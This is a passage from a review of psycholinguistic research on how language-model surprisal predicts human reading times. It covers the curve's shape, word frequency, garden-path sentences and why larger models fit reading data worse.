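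*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test. It combines six public English datasets with over 2.2 million observations. Two of the datasets use the same stories, and one of those two comes from the Maze task, in which readers choose at each step between the true next word and a wrong one.

| Dataset | Readers | Method | Texts | Observations |
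|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 35 | Self-paced reading | Short passages of American English | 136,907 |
| Dundee | 10 | Eye tracking | Newspaper articles | 408,439 |
| GECO | 14 | Eye tracking | An Agatha Christie novel | 374,179 |
| Natural Stories | 178 | Self-paced reading | Ten stories and non-fiction pieces | 1,013,377 |
| Natural Stories | 95 | Maze | The same ten pieces | 97,527 |
| Provo | 84 | Eye tracking | 55 short passages from online sources | 213,224 |

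"Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time" used word probabilities from an n-gram model, a probabilistic grammar, GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3. The study related these to reading times with neural networks that could let a word's effect continue while the reader moved on to later words. Some networks could learn a curve of any shape, while others had to use raw probability or surprisal raised to a power between 1/2 and 2. The study then compared how well each network predicted reading times it had not seen in training.

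Every version using surprisal predicted reading times better than the one using raw probability. Among the powers of surprisal, the straight line did best overall, and the unrestricted curve did no better. If reading time depended on raw probability instead of surprisal, the curve would have been nearly flat for words with probabilities below about 2%, but reading times kept rising as probability fell.

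Shain and colleagues also tested a mixture of the two accounts, in which readers save time by preparing for likely words but need time to revise their beliefs. Raw probability helped predict reading time beyond surprisal in only two datasets. In the larger of those, the effect was the opposite of the predicted one, with more probable words taking longer to read. When they reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's data with GPT-2 probabilities instead of cloze probabilities, a logarithmic relation fitted better than a linear one. Cloze probabilities are least precise for unlikely words, where the two accounts differ most.

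The upward curve appeared only in the self-paced Natural Stories data, where surprisal to the power 4/3 outperformed the straight line. Hoover and colleagues had based their claim on the same dataset, and Shain and colleagues conclude that the pattern is not typical of reading in general. Both analyses were published before the one-word shift in the Natural Stories reading times was discovered, so they presumably used the shifted times. The dataset supplies nearly half of the 2.2 million observations, so the error also affects the case for the straight line, although the other five datasets support it separately.

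The shape of the curve relating surprisal to reading time also depends on the language model. For the larger models in Shain and colleagues' study, the best-fitting curve bent upwards, with a power of 4/3 for GPT-J and 2 for GPT-3. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen some of the texts in training, since all of them are online. Memorised text would have surprisals that are too low, especially at the most surprising words. If reading time rises in a straight line with the reader's own surprisal, compressing the high values in this way would make the line look steeper at that end. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models on other data and found that some of the models with the lowest perplexity gave curves that bent downwards. Because better models bent the curve up in one study and down in the other, the bend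 probably depends more on the models and texts than on readers.

Outside English, Wilcox and colleagues found no language in which a freely fitted curve predicted gaze duration significantly better than a straight line. This is weaker evidence than a direct test for an upward curve, because finding no bend in 12 articles does not rule out a slight one. Shain and colleagues likewise found that raising surprisal to any of a broad range of powers around 1 fitted almost equally well. They consider squared surprisal too steep but cannot exclude a mild upward curve. The straight line is the best available estimate for a text with a few very surprising words, but those words could take somewhat more or less time to read than it predicts.

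### Separating surprisal from word frequency

Surprisal and word frequency overlap, and the overlap follows from the definition of surprisal. For a word $w$ in context $c$,

$$-\log_2 P(w \mid c) = -\log_2 P(w) - \log_2 \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on how common the word is overall. The second measures, in bits, how much more likely the context makes the word than usual. Suppose "cauldron" makes up about one word in a million, which gives a first term of 20 bits. If "She purchased a" raises its probability to 1/16,384, its surprisal is 14 bits. If "She stirred the boiling" raises it to 1/16, its surprisal is 4 bits.

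Every word's surprisal therefore includes its frequency, and the two nearly coincide where the context gives little information about the word. A regression that contains both can measure what each adds beyond the other, but the data alone cannot assign the part they predict in common to one of them. Any claim about how much of reading time surprisal explains depends on how that shared part is assigned. If it is credited to surprisal, context seems to matter a great deal, but if it is credited to frequency, the contribution of context shrinks to the part of surprisal that does not come from frequency.

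In *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, Shain (2024) used the "cauldron" sentences as an example and asked whether word frequency still affects reading time once surprisal is accounted for. On Levy's account it should not, because rare words are hard only to the extent that they are unexpected. On the rival account, readers must also retrieve each word from memory, and they retrieve common words faster whatever the context. Earlier results were mixed, and one of Shain's previous studies had found no separate effect of frequency.

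He used the same six datasets as his study with Meister, took surprisal from GPT-2, and estimated frequency from 6.5 billion words of web text. Pairing the datasets with different reading measures gave eleven comparisons. Adding frequency to surprisal improved the predictions of reading time in ten of them, and adding surprisal to frequency improved them in nine. The two effects were roughly additive, so a rare word took about the same extra time to read whether or not the context had made it likely. They interacted in only one comparison, and only weakly. A controlled eye-movement experiment from 2026, *Parafoveal preview differentially modulates word frequency and contextual predictability effects during reading*, found no interaction, although some earlier experiments had reported one for extremely predictable words.

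A rare word takes longer to read than a common one, even when the context makes it nearly certain and its surprisal is close to zero. Two texts with the same surprisals can therefore differ in reading time if one uses rarer words.

Shain also examined the distribution of reading times, which has a long tail of slow readings. Low frequency and high surprisal both seemed mainly to stretch that tail instead of slowing every reading a little. For surprisal, the pattern held in seven of the eleven comparisons but not when he combined the datasets. If the pattern is real, 3 ms per bit is an average over many readings that hardly change and a few that take much longer.

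Shain gives two possible explanations for the separate effect of frequency. Readers may retrieve common words from memory faster, or frequency may make up for a flaw in the surprisal estimates. Unlike people, GPT-2 has exact access to up to 1,024 tokens of context. A reader who has forgotten part of the context has to rely on which words usually follow the last few, or on which words are common in general. If so, surprisal based on only the last word or two should help predict reading times even when GPT-2's surprisal is already in the regression. Surprisal based on only the previous word did improve predictions across the datasets as a whole, though not in most of them individually.

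An earlier paper, *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021), also reported that nearby words matter beyond surprisal in the full context, which contradicts Levy's causal bottleneck. Distant context still contributes something, however, since the surprisal effect in *From Exposure to Expectation* shrank as mGPT received less of the preceding text. An increase of one standard deviation in surprisal went with an increase of 0.073 standard deviations in log total duration when the model had the previous 20 words, and of 0.050, about two thirds as much, when it had only three.

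Readers may also slow down before they reach a word that they expect to be hard to predict. Contextual entropy measures this expected difficulty as the average surprisal of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. It is low after "once upon a" and high after "she saw the". *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022) found that entropy helps predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal on most of its four English datasets, and that it sometimes predicts them better than surprisal does. Wilcox and colleagues found a weaker effect in their eleven languages. Adding entropy to surprisal improved predictions slightly in most languages, but replacing surprisal with entropy usually made them worse. The time spent on a word may therefore partly reflect how uncertain the reader was before seeing it, not just how unlikely the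 word was.

### Readers and tasks

The figures so far come from people who read a text once, for its general meaning, with no other task. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used Berzak and colleagues' OneStop data, from 360 readers, to see what happens when these conditions change. Half of the readers saw a comprehension question before each paragraph, so they could read for the answer, and the other half saw it only afterward. Everyone read ten articles and then reread two of them.

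Reading time rose roughly linearly with surprisal in all four combinations of task and repetition, but the slope was shallower when people were looking for an answer or rereading. Surprisal also improved predictions of reading time by less in those conditions. People looking for a particular fact skim the rest of the text, so the words there have less chance to slow them down. The relationship was linear both inside and outside the passage that contained the answer.

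They then tried to give the language model the same context as the reader. Putting the question before the paragraph did not make surprisal a better predictor of reading times. For the second reading, they put the paragraph itself into the context. The model had then effectively memorised the text, so nearly every surprisal fell close to zero and the predictions were useless. People also read faster the second time, but unexpected words still slowed them down. A model that already has a text in its context therefore gives it a perplexity close to 1, which does not predict how a person will reread it.

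Doing a second task while reading can also weaken the effect of surprisal on reading time. Schuckart, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, had 175 people aged 18 to 85 read short German newspaper articles one word at a time. In some blocks, readers also had to report when a word's colour matched the colour of the word one or two places earlier. The group suspected that predicting words requires attention and working memory, which remembering colours also takes up.

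The extra task lengthened reading times by about 61% in the easier version and 121% in the harder one, and correct answers to the comprehension questions fell from 93% to 80% and 73%. The effect of surprisal, measured as a proportion of reading time, dropped by about 64% and 74%. The drop in milliseconds was smaller because reading times had grown. For a reader of average age, surprisal still added nearly 60% as many milliseconds as it had without the extra task. A preregistered replication with 96 other people again showed the weaker effect.

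Schuckart and colleagues conclude that predicting words uses mental resources. Their design also allows a simpler explanation, that people busy with colours press the key once they have dealt with the colour, so the time between presses depends less on the word. Their surprisal estimates are also coarse, since GPT-2 saw only the two preceding words. They chose that length because an earlier study had found that it improves GPT-2's prediction of reading times. The Spanish result, in which the effect grew with longer contexts, seems to conflict with that finding, although it concerns the size of the effect and not the quality of the predictions.

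The effect of age depended on the second task. Without that task, older readers showed a stronger surprisal effect than younger ones, and the youngest showed no reliable effect. With the easier colour task, younger readers showed the stronger effect, and with the harder one, older readers did again. The effect also varies with reading speed. *On forward inferences of fast and slow readers*, a 2015 eye-movement study, found that a word's predictability had no reliable effect on the first fixations of fast readers, while among slow readers the effect grew as the fixations became longer. A single slope fitted to all readers therefore averages over large differences between them.

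Readers see part of the next word before their eyes reach it. When experimenters hide this preview by showing a different word or random letters until the eyes arrive, predictability no longer affects first-fixation or first-pass duration, though it still affects go-past duration. Some researchers conclude that prediction mainly helps readers identify a word they can barely see. Shain and colleagues reply that three of their six datasets offered no preview and still showed strong effects. They suggest that readers normally begin to process the next word during the preview, so hiding it only delays the effect. They could not test this because none of their data included a hidden preview.

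### The texts behind the evidence

When people read attentively in their own language, a word takes longer to read as its surprisal rises, by a few milliseconds per bit on first reading, after allowing for its length and frequency. The evidence comes almost entirely from prose written or edited for the public: newspaper articles, a detective novel, stories, encyclopedia-style articles and short website passages. Some of it was unusually easy or hard on purpose. The MECO articles were simplified, Schuckart and colleagues chose texts that were as easy to understand as possible, and Natural Stories adds rare words and unusual constructions while keeping the stories natural. None of these collections consists of rough notes, computer code or worked calculations.

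Researchers also remove many words before analyzing the data. Shain and colleagues left out words at sentence boundaries. Gruteke Klein and colleagues dropped words that the reader never fixated, words with punctuation attached, words at the start or end of a paragraph, and words with a surprisal above 20 bits (a probability of less than about one in a million), which left 1.2 million of 2.5 million observations. These exclusions are reasonable for studying ordinary words in running sentences, but they remove much of what a text full of symbols, abbreviations and fragments would contain.

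## Sentences that are harder than their surprisal

The texts in these collections consist mostly of simple sentences. Difficult constructions are so rare that surprisal could fail on nearly all of them and still predict reading times well across the whole collection. Psycholinguists therefore write deliberately difficult sentences and compare the extra time readers take with the extra time surprisal predicts.

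### Where readers slow down in a garden-path sentence

The best-known garden-path sentence is Thomas Bever's example from 1970, "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb, so the sentence seems complete at "barn" and "fell" doesn't seem to fit. The sentence means that the horse that was raced past the barn fell. The garden-path effect is the extra time readers spend on "fell" and the words just after it, compared with the same words in a control sentence that includes "that was".

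Surprisal theory explains the effect without any special mechanism. Readers keep both analyses open but give the right one very little probability. "Fell" fits only that analysis, so it is improbable and takes longer to read. In two-stage theories, readers keep only one or a few analyses and have to rebuild the sentence, a process called reanalysis, when none of them fits the next word. Surprisal theory is easier to test because it also predicts the size of the effect. If each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time in every sentence, the rate measured on easy sentences should also predict the slowdown on garden paths.

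van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, applied this test to self-paced reading times from earlier experiments, in which people read garden-path sentences mixed with ordinary filler sentences. They calculated surprisal with a recurrent neural network that had learned from 80 million words of Wikipedia. On the filler sentences, a bit of surprisal had no reliable effect on the word itself, but it added 1.1 ms to the next word and just under 0.4 ms to each of the two words after that. The total of about 2 ms per bit is roughly half of what Smith and Levy found.

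One of the garden paths was "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid". The soldiers seem to be giving the warning until "conducted" shows that they received it. The control sentence has "who were warned" instead of "warned". The table applies the filler rates to this sentence, assuming that "conducted" is ten bits more surprising than in the control and that the other words the sentences share are equally surprising in both.

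| Word | Readers' slowdown | Predicted slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| conducted | Almost none | 0 ms |
| the | Clear | 11 ms |
| midnight | Clear, perhaps a little smaller | 3.7 ms |

Surprisal gets the timing of the slowdown roughly right, since both the predicted and observed delays come after the critical word, but it underestimates the size. For sentences of this type, readers slowed by an average of 22 ms over the three words, while ten extra bits would predict about 5 ms. To predict 22 ms at the same rates, "conducted" would need about 45 extra bits, making it more than 30 trillion times less likely than in the control.

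The models also ranked the constructions wrongly, so a different rate of milliseconds per bit would not solve the problem. Readers slowed by 15 ms in sentences like "The employees understood the contract would be changed" and by 28 ms in sentences like "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset", but the models predicted slightly more difficulty for the "understood" sentences.

Van Schijndel and Linzen checked several other explanations. Wikipedia's long sentences might have exposed the network to too much complex grammar, so they trained another on soap opera dialogue, where sentences average nine words instead of 27. The slowdowns it predicted were just as small. The networks could assign very low probabilities, since surprisals above 18 bits were fairly common in the filler sentences. They also favored continuations that fit the wrong analysis, as readers do.

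### A benchmark with 2,000 readers

The earlier experiments had 224 and 73 participants, too few to rank the constructions reliably. For *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, who all read every type of sentence. The three garden paths shared the same critical words, so differences between them could not come from the words. The table shows how much longer people spent on the word after the critical one than they did in the control sentence. Parentheses mark what the control adds.

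| Sentence | Slowdown | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms | 179–224 ms |
| When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms | 117–184 ms |
| The girl found (that) the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms | 34–92 ms |
| Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately (control: "the doctor stops") | 57 ms | 45–70 ms |

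For the "fed" sentences, GPT-2 surprisal predicted a slowdown of 7.1 ms and surprisal from a recurrent network predicted 6.6 ms, but the observed slowdown was about 30 times as large. The observed slowdown was about ten times the prediction for the "found" sentences and seven times the prediction for the ungrammatical "doctors stops" sentences. The predictions for the three types of garden path overlapped, although readers slowed by very different amounts on each type. The models also predicted poorly which sentences of the same type were hardest, capturing at best about half of the explainable variation.

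The effects Huang and colleagues observed are much larger than those van Schijndel and Linzen used. Huang and colleagues suggest that their participants had less chance to get used to each construction, since they read only four sentences of each type among 92. The researchers also averaged raw reading times, so a few very long pauses could raise the mean. When they repeated the analysis with the logarithm of reading time, the effects shrank considerably, but surprisal still greatly underpredicted them.

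The extra time did not always lead readers to the right meaning. Participants correctly answered only 44% of questions about sentences of that type, such as whether the girl fed the lamb. They scored 37% on the "attacked" sentences and 91% on the fillers.

The "doctors stops" sentences are hard to explain by surprisal alone. The ungrammatical verb should be very unexpected, yet it slowed readers less than "remained" did in the two harder garden paths. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may attribute the error to a typo or their own memory and move on, whereas a garden path has a correct analysis that they must find. By the same reasoning, they doubt that lossy-context surprisal, which assumes an imperfect memory of the preceding words, would help explain garden paths. Under that theory, readers of "When the girl attacked the lamb remained" might mentally insert the missing comma, which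 would make "remained" easier to read.

### Whether models keep too many analyses open

The gap might come from the language models instead of surprisal theory, if the models' predictions differ from readers' expectations. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022), Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen gave more weight to a model's predictions about grammar than to its predictions about particular words. This brought the predicted garden-path effects somewhat closer to the observed ones, but the predicted effects were still much too small.

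In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested a more specific explanation, that models keep more grammatical analyses of a sentence open than people can. If so, "remained" should surprise a reader who has dropped the right analysis more than the model's surprisal predicts, because the model still gives that analysis some weight.

Suppose the right analysis of "The girl fed the lamb" is 1% likely and makes "remained" 10% likely as the next word, while the wrong analysis makes it 0.01% likely. If the reader keeps both analyses open, the total probability of "remained" is about 0.0011, a surprisal of 9.8 bits. If the reader has dropped the right analysis, the probability falls to 0.0001 and the surprisal rises to 13.3 bits, a difference of 3.5 bits, or 7 ms at 2 ms per bit.

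GPT-2 has no explicit list of parses that could be directly limited. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict the next word from an explicit parse of the words so far. After each word, the program kept only the most probable parses and averaged their predictions. The limit ranged from one parse to 1,000. The researchers trained 20 such models, using two text collections and two parsing strategies. In an extreme condition, they removed every parse consistent with the correct analysis, so the model had to follow the garden-path analysis.

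Keeping fewer parses raised the predicted effects, which were largest with roughly two to ten parses. They were smallest with one, because a single parse was often so poor that "remained" was very surprising even in the control sentence. All the predictions, even in the forced condition, fell far short of the times Huang and colleagues had recorded. The models gave "remained" too much probability even under an analysis that made it ungrammatical. Predictions for the filler sentences improved until the number of parses reached about 25, which is evidence against a fixed limit on that number.

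The forced condition also rules out other limits on parses, because they could only change which parses remain open. It does not rule out a model that gives ungrammatical words much lower probabilities.

### Where the eyes go back

Self-paced reading cannot show whether readers go back to repair a wrong analysis. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people who read the benchmark's sentences in full. They also calculated 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models that differed in design and training.

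The researchers separated cases where a reader went straight on after the critical word from cases where the reader's eyes jumped back. When readers went on, surprisal predicted most of the slowdown. It could not account for how much more often readers jumped back, or for the time they spent rereading. The pattern held across all 409 sets of estimates, so it is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one model.

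The eye-tracking team concludes that surprisal captures the cost of routine processing but not the cost of noticing or repairing a wrong analysis. This calls for some caution, because readers who kept going may sometimes have missed the problem entirely. The conclusion does fit the self-paced results, since those readers cannot look back and have to make any repair before pressing the key.

### Models trained to be surprised

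Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, asked whether any language model could reproduce these effects through surprisal. They continued training GPT-2 on the benchmark's garden-path sentences so that its surprisals, converted to milliseconds, came closer to the recorded reading times. They also added a penalty that kept the conversion rate, in milliseconds per bit, near its original value. Without it, training had lowered the surprisal of ordinary words, which inflated the rate.

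They tested each model on sentences it had not seen, with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. Before training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% of the slowdown in the "fed" sentences, 19% in the "found" sentences and 15% in the "attacked" sentences. After training, it predicted 73%, 83% and 73%, and its predictions put the three constructions in the same order as readers' slowdowns. The figures before training are about twice those of Huang and colleagues for the same data, which suggests that the size of the gap between predicted and observed slowdowns depends partly on the regression.

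The effect of training carried over to other sentences. A model trained only on the "fed" type predicted a slowdown of 51.5 ms for the "found" type, up from 9.6 ms before training. The trained models' surprisals also predicted reading times better on three collections of ordinary prose, but their next-word predictions got worse. On one of these collections, Natural Stories, the smallest model's perplexity rose from 53 to 80, an increase of about 0.6 bits per token. Training therefore brought surprisal closer to readers' effort while raising the perplexity of text that was no harder to read than before.

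The argument that garden paths refute surprisal theory relied on every available model failing to account for the slowdown, so this success weakens it. The success is weaker evidence that surprisal causes the slowdown because, as Cotterell objects, the models learned from reading times. They may simply encode the difficulty of reanalysis as surprisal.

Yoshida and colleagues also tried the method on a difficulty that they did not think surprisal could explain. Readers take longer over "attacked" in an object relative clause ("the reporter that the senator attacked") than in a subject relative clause ("the reporter that attacked the senator"). Ordinary GPT-2 models predicted the opposite, and even the best trained model captured only 22% of the slowdown. The training also usually worsened predictions for ordinary prose. These results suggest that the method cannot fit every kind of difficulty,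 but the test used only 24 pairs of sentences, and Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more data would change the outcome.

### Difficulty that comes from memory

Surprisal mispredicts the difficulty of object relative clauses because they give the reader more information before the verb than subject relative clauses do. After "The reporter that the senator", a verb is very likely, so surprisal theory predicts that "attacked" will be easy to read. Edward Gibson's dependency locality theory attributes the slowdown there to memory. At "attacked", the reader has to retrieve "the reporter", and this gets harder as the distance between the linked words grows.

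Huang and colleagues also found slower reading at the verb of object relative clauses but no clear difference at "the" or the noun, although surprisal theory predicts the difficulty at "the", where the unexpected clause begins. They caution that the delay at the verb could be effort spilling over from the preceding words. Other experiments with less spillover have found slower reading at both places, which would allow both surprisal and memory to contribute to the difficulty.

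Nested clauses add more such links. "The reporter that the senator that the mayor trusted attacked resigned" is grammatical, but most people have to work out who did what. After "mayor", a reader who has followed the structure knows that three verbs must come, so the verbs themselves need not be surprising. The difficulty is in matching each verb to its noun, and eight words separate "resigned" from "reporter". The benchmark contains only single relative clauses, so it does not measure how much difficulty deeper nesting adds.

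Many supporters of surprisal theory accept that surprisal is only one source of difficulty among several. Van Schijndel and Linzen know of no one who attributes all difficulty with sentence structure to it, and Levy himself has argued for adding memory demands. Adding them accounts for the difficulty of relative clauses, but it gives up the strong form of Levy's causal bottleneck, in which structure affects difficulty only through word probabilities. It does not account for the difficulty of garden paths, because the ambiguous sentence and its control place nearly the same demands on memory.

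Reanalysing a garden-path sentence seems to take effort beyond what surprisal measures. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen suggest that surprisal could measure the effort of normal reading, while a sudden spike in it signals that the current analysis has failed and triggers a separate repair. Researchers disagree about how that repair works. One proposal is that the effort of repair depends on how far a phrase must move in the sentence's structure. In the "attacked" sentence, "the lamb" has to move into a different clause, whereas in the "found" sentence it stays within the same verb phrase, which would explain why readers recover from it more easily. Another proposal is that readers block the failed analysis and process the words again, spending the usual effort on them twice.

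### What this means for scores built on surprisal

A score based only on surprisal misses most of these difficulties. In Huang and colleagues' data, the critical word of a "fed" sentence and the two after it took more than 300 ms longer to read than in the control, while GPT-2 gave them only about 4 more bits of surprisal. In a 500-token text, those 4 bits raise the average surprisal per token by 0.008 bits and the perplexity by about 0.6%. Adding "who was" to the sentence would spare readers the delay and a likely misunderstanding, but would barely change the score. An object relative clause can even lower the surprisal of the verb that readers find hard.

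A sentence can therefore be predictable word by word and still be hard to parse. Such sentences are rare in edited prose, so they have little effect on its average reading time. They are probably more common in text that leaves out commas and small words such as "that", since these omissions create the ambiguity in the "attacked" and "found" sentences.

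## Larger models fit human reading times worse

The garden-path studies tested surprisal on deliberately difficult sentences. Other studies use ordinary texts and vary the language model. Within a family of large transformers, the larger models have lower perplexity, but their surprisals fit reading times worse. Psycholinguists call this inverse scaling. It contradicts an assumption that had seemed safe for years, that a model that predicts the next word better also predicts reading times better.

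### How the trend reversed

Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) compared several n-gram models and one small recurrent network on gaze durations from the Dundee Corpus. Models with lower perplexity fit better, and the relation was nearly linear. Studies over the next three years added larger recurrent networks and transformers and mostly confirmed the trend. This was consistent with the scaling implication Cotterell later described, that models closer to the statistics of written text should also predict reading times better.

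In 2020, Hao and colleagues found that the linear relationship between a model's perplexity and its fit to human reading times did not hold across different types of model. N-gram models trained on the same text followed it, but newer networks deviated from it in both directions. Hao and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a transformer on the same small Wikipedia collection. The recurrent network had a perplexity of 224 on the Dundee texts and raised the log-likelihood of gaze durations by 84.8, while the transformer had a much worse perplexity of 341 but raised the log-likelihood by 95.5. These exceptions weakened the trend without reversing it, because the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had both the lowest perplexity in the study and the best fit. In 2021, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and others reported that lower perplexity did not reliably bring a better fit in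 Japanese either.

Oh, Clark and Schuler came across the reversal in 2022, in a follow-up to a study of parsers. They compared all four sizes of GPT-2, and each increase in size worsened the fit to both self-paced reading and eye-tracking data. The models ranked the same when the researchers added word frequency to the baseline and when they allowed for effort spilling over from earlier words. Four models from one family were too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not test the trend for statistical significance.

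### Seventeen models from three families

Oh and Schuler then repeated the comparison with 17 transformers that predict the next word from the preceding ones. Within a family, the models differ mainly in size.

| Family | Number of models | Parameters | Training text (estimated tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124 million to 1.6 billion | 15 billion |
| GPT-Neo, including GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 5 | 125 million to 20 billion | 247 billion |
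| OPT | 8 | 125 million to 66 billion | 180 billion |

Some of the reading times came from the Natural Stories Corpus, in which 181 people read ten stories by self-paced reading. Oh and Schuler removed the first and last word of each sentence, implausibly short or long times, and readers who had answered three or fewer comprehension questions correctly, which left 770,102 observations. The rest came from the Dundee Corpus, in which ten people read 67 editorials, and consisted of 195,507 go-past durations. The baseline regression for the Dundee data controlled for how far the eyes had jumped, as well as for factors such as word length.

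On both datasets, each larger model in a family fit human reading times worse than the next smaller one. The gain in fit rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of perplexity, which is higher for models that predict words less accurately. This upward slope was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of model family and dataset. For GPT-2 on Natural Stories, the slope was also upward but fell just short of significance.

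Across model families, perplexity alone does not determine which model fits reading times better. The smaller OPT models had lower perplexity and a better fit than GPT-2 models of about the same size. Oh and Schuler attribute the difference to training data because the two families have very similar designs. But more data did not always improve the fit, since the GPT-Neo models were trained on the most text and fit no better than OPT.

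The study came out before the maintainers of Natural Stories announced the one-word shift in their reading times, so half of its evidence presumably relies on misaligned data. The Dundee half is unaffected and shows the same trend.

### Names, nouns and adjectives

To find which words caused the trend, Oh and Schuler examined the regressions' errors. They labelled each word with its part of speech, its place in the sentence's structure, and whether it belonged to a proper name. For each group, they measured how fast the errors grew as the models' perplexity fell. They set aside the group whose errors grew fastest and repeated the search on the remaining words.

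Names ranked at or near the top for every family on both datasets, along with other nouns and adjectives. The regressions predicted reading times that were too short for these words, and the shortfall grew with model size. Large models predict many of them accurately. After "Elvis", for instance, they give "Presley" a probability close to 1, so its surprisal is very low. But other research has found that people take longer to read famous names than common nouns such as "a singer". From the smallest model to the largest, average surprisal on these groups typically fell by more than 2 bits, a larger drop than over the texts as a whole.

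Words such as "could" and "would" showed the opposite error: their predicted reading times were too long. Their surprisal differed by less than 1 bit between the smallest and largest models. Oh and Schuler attribute the error to the regression's slope. Larger models produce lower surprisals overall, so the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit, which overestimates reading times for words whose surprisal has hardly changed.

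Suppose readers spend 36 extra milliseconds on a name and 12 on "would". A small model gives the two words surprisals of 12 and 4 bits, and a large model gives them 8 and 3.5 bits. The table shows the best single slope for each model, assuming the two kinds of word are equally common and the regression has no constant.

| | Slope | Predicted for the name | Predicted for "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
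| Readers | – | 36 ms | 12 ms |
| Small model | 3 ms per bit | 36 ms | 12 ms |
| Large model | 4.3 ms per bit | 34.6 ms | 15.1 ms |

The fit is worse because the large model lowers the two surprisals by different proportions. If it had lowered both by the same proportion, a steeper slope would have corrected for the change exactly.

Sentence structure played a smaller part. With the OPT models on Natural Stories, the regressions also underestimated reading times for words that complete a link to a distant earlier word, such as a verb far from its subject. Memory theories predict difficulty at these words, and the underestimate also grew with model size.

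### The effect of training

Larger models usually train on more text than the models in the early studies did, so the effects of size and training data were hard to separate. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated them using eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and their developers published copies saved at many points during training.

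On both Natural Stories and Dundee, most of the models fit reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point, fit did not vary systematically with model size. Further training worsened the fit, especially for larger models. By the end of training, after more than 140 times as much text, the smallest of the eight models fit best, and fit worsened with each increase in size.

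The figure of two billion is approximate. The nearest saved copies on either side had processed about 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so the true peak could lie anywhere between them. According to the paper, adding word frequency to the regression might also move the peak.

To find where the older trend turns into the newer one, they trained eight models on about 21 billion tokens, the largest of them the size of the smallest Pythia model. At the end of training, a tiny network with only two layers fit reading times best. Smaller models fit worse, as in the studies up to 2020, and larger ones also fit worse, as in the studies since 2022. When they plotted fit against log perplexity, models of different sizes lay along a single curve that rose and then fell as perplexity decreased.

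This explains most of the disagreement between the early and later studies. The early models were small or had trained on little text, so lower perplexity still improved the fit. Fully trained models from 2019 onwards had usually passed the peak. The older models were not necessarily better predictors, since Oh and Schuler had found in their 17-model study that models from a 2020 paper generally fit reading times less well than GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT.

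### Leaked texts

Shain and colleagues made the most extreme comparison of sizes. On their six English datasets, the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times much better than GPT-3, which has about a thousand times as many parameters, was trained on more text and has lower perplexity. They had not set out to compare model sizes and called the finding incidental. They suggested that very large models may predict the next word better than people do. Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, suggested that the large models may also have seen the reading texts in training.

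If leaks of test passages into training data affected larger models more, inverse scaling might come from memorisation. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched for the texts of five English reading datasets in the Pythia training data and in an open copy of the GPT-2 training data. Only some of the short Provo passages appeared in full, and most of those appeared fewer than ten times among billions of tokens. For most other passages, the longest match was a small part of the text.

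They then trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the reading texts. The larger models still fit worse on all five datasets. When they continued training the models on the reading texts, the larger models' fit dropped more than the smaller models' did.

Leakage can therefore exaggerate inverse scaling but is not needed to produce it. The search could have missed reworded passages in the training data. It also did not include GPT-3's training data, so it is unclear how much of GPT-3's poor result comes from memorised text.

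### Other languages

Two studies from 2023 used the multilingual MECO eye-tracking data and reached opposite conclusions about model size.

De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*, compared how well four sizes of the multilingual model XGLM, from 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters, fit reading times in ten languages. The smallest model fit first fixations and gaze durations best, though for gaze duration its lead over the next size up, with 1.7 billion parameters, was small. The 1.7-billion-parameter model fit total reading time, which includes rereading, best on average. They suggest that early measures reflect simple processes that a smaller network describes better, while rereading reflects how a word fits into its sentence, which takes a larger network to capture.

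In the same paper that raised the question of leaks, Wilcox and colleagues trained 104 small transformers on Wikipedia text in 13 languages. For each language, they trained seven models on between one million and one billion tokens and an eighth on all the available text. In 11 languages, models that predicted words better also fit gaze durations better. In Finnish and German, the trend was reversed but not significant.

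The two results are compatible if fit improves and then declines as models get better. Most of the models in the 13-language study trained on less than the two billion tokens at which Pythia's fit peaked, and Wilcox and colleagues note that even their best models were far weaker than those in Oh and Schuler's 17-model comparison. Most of the XGLM models were past the peak. Model quality may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also differ in other ways. For example, one used a single multilingual model family, while the other used separate models for each language.

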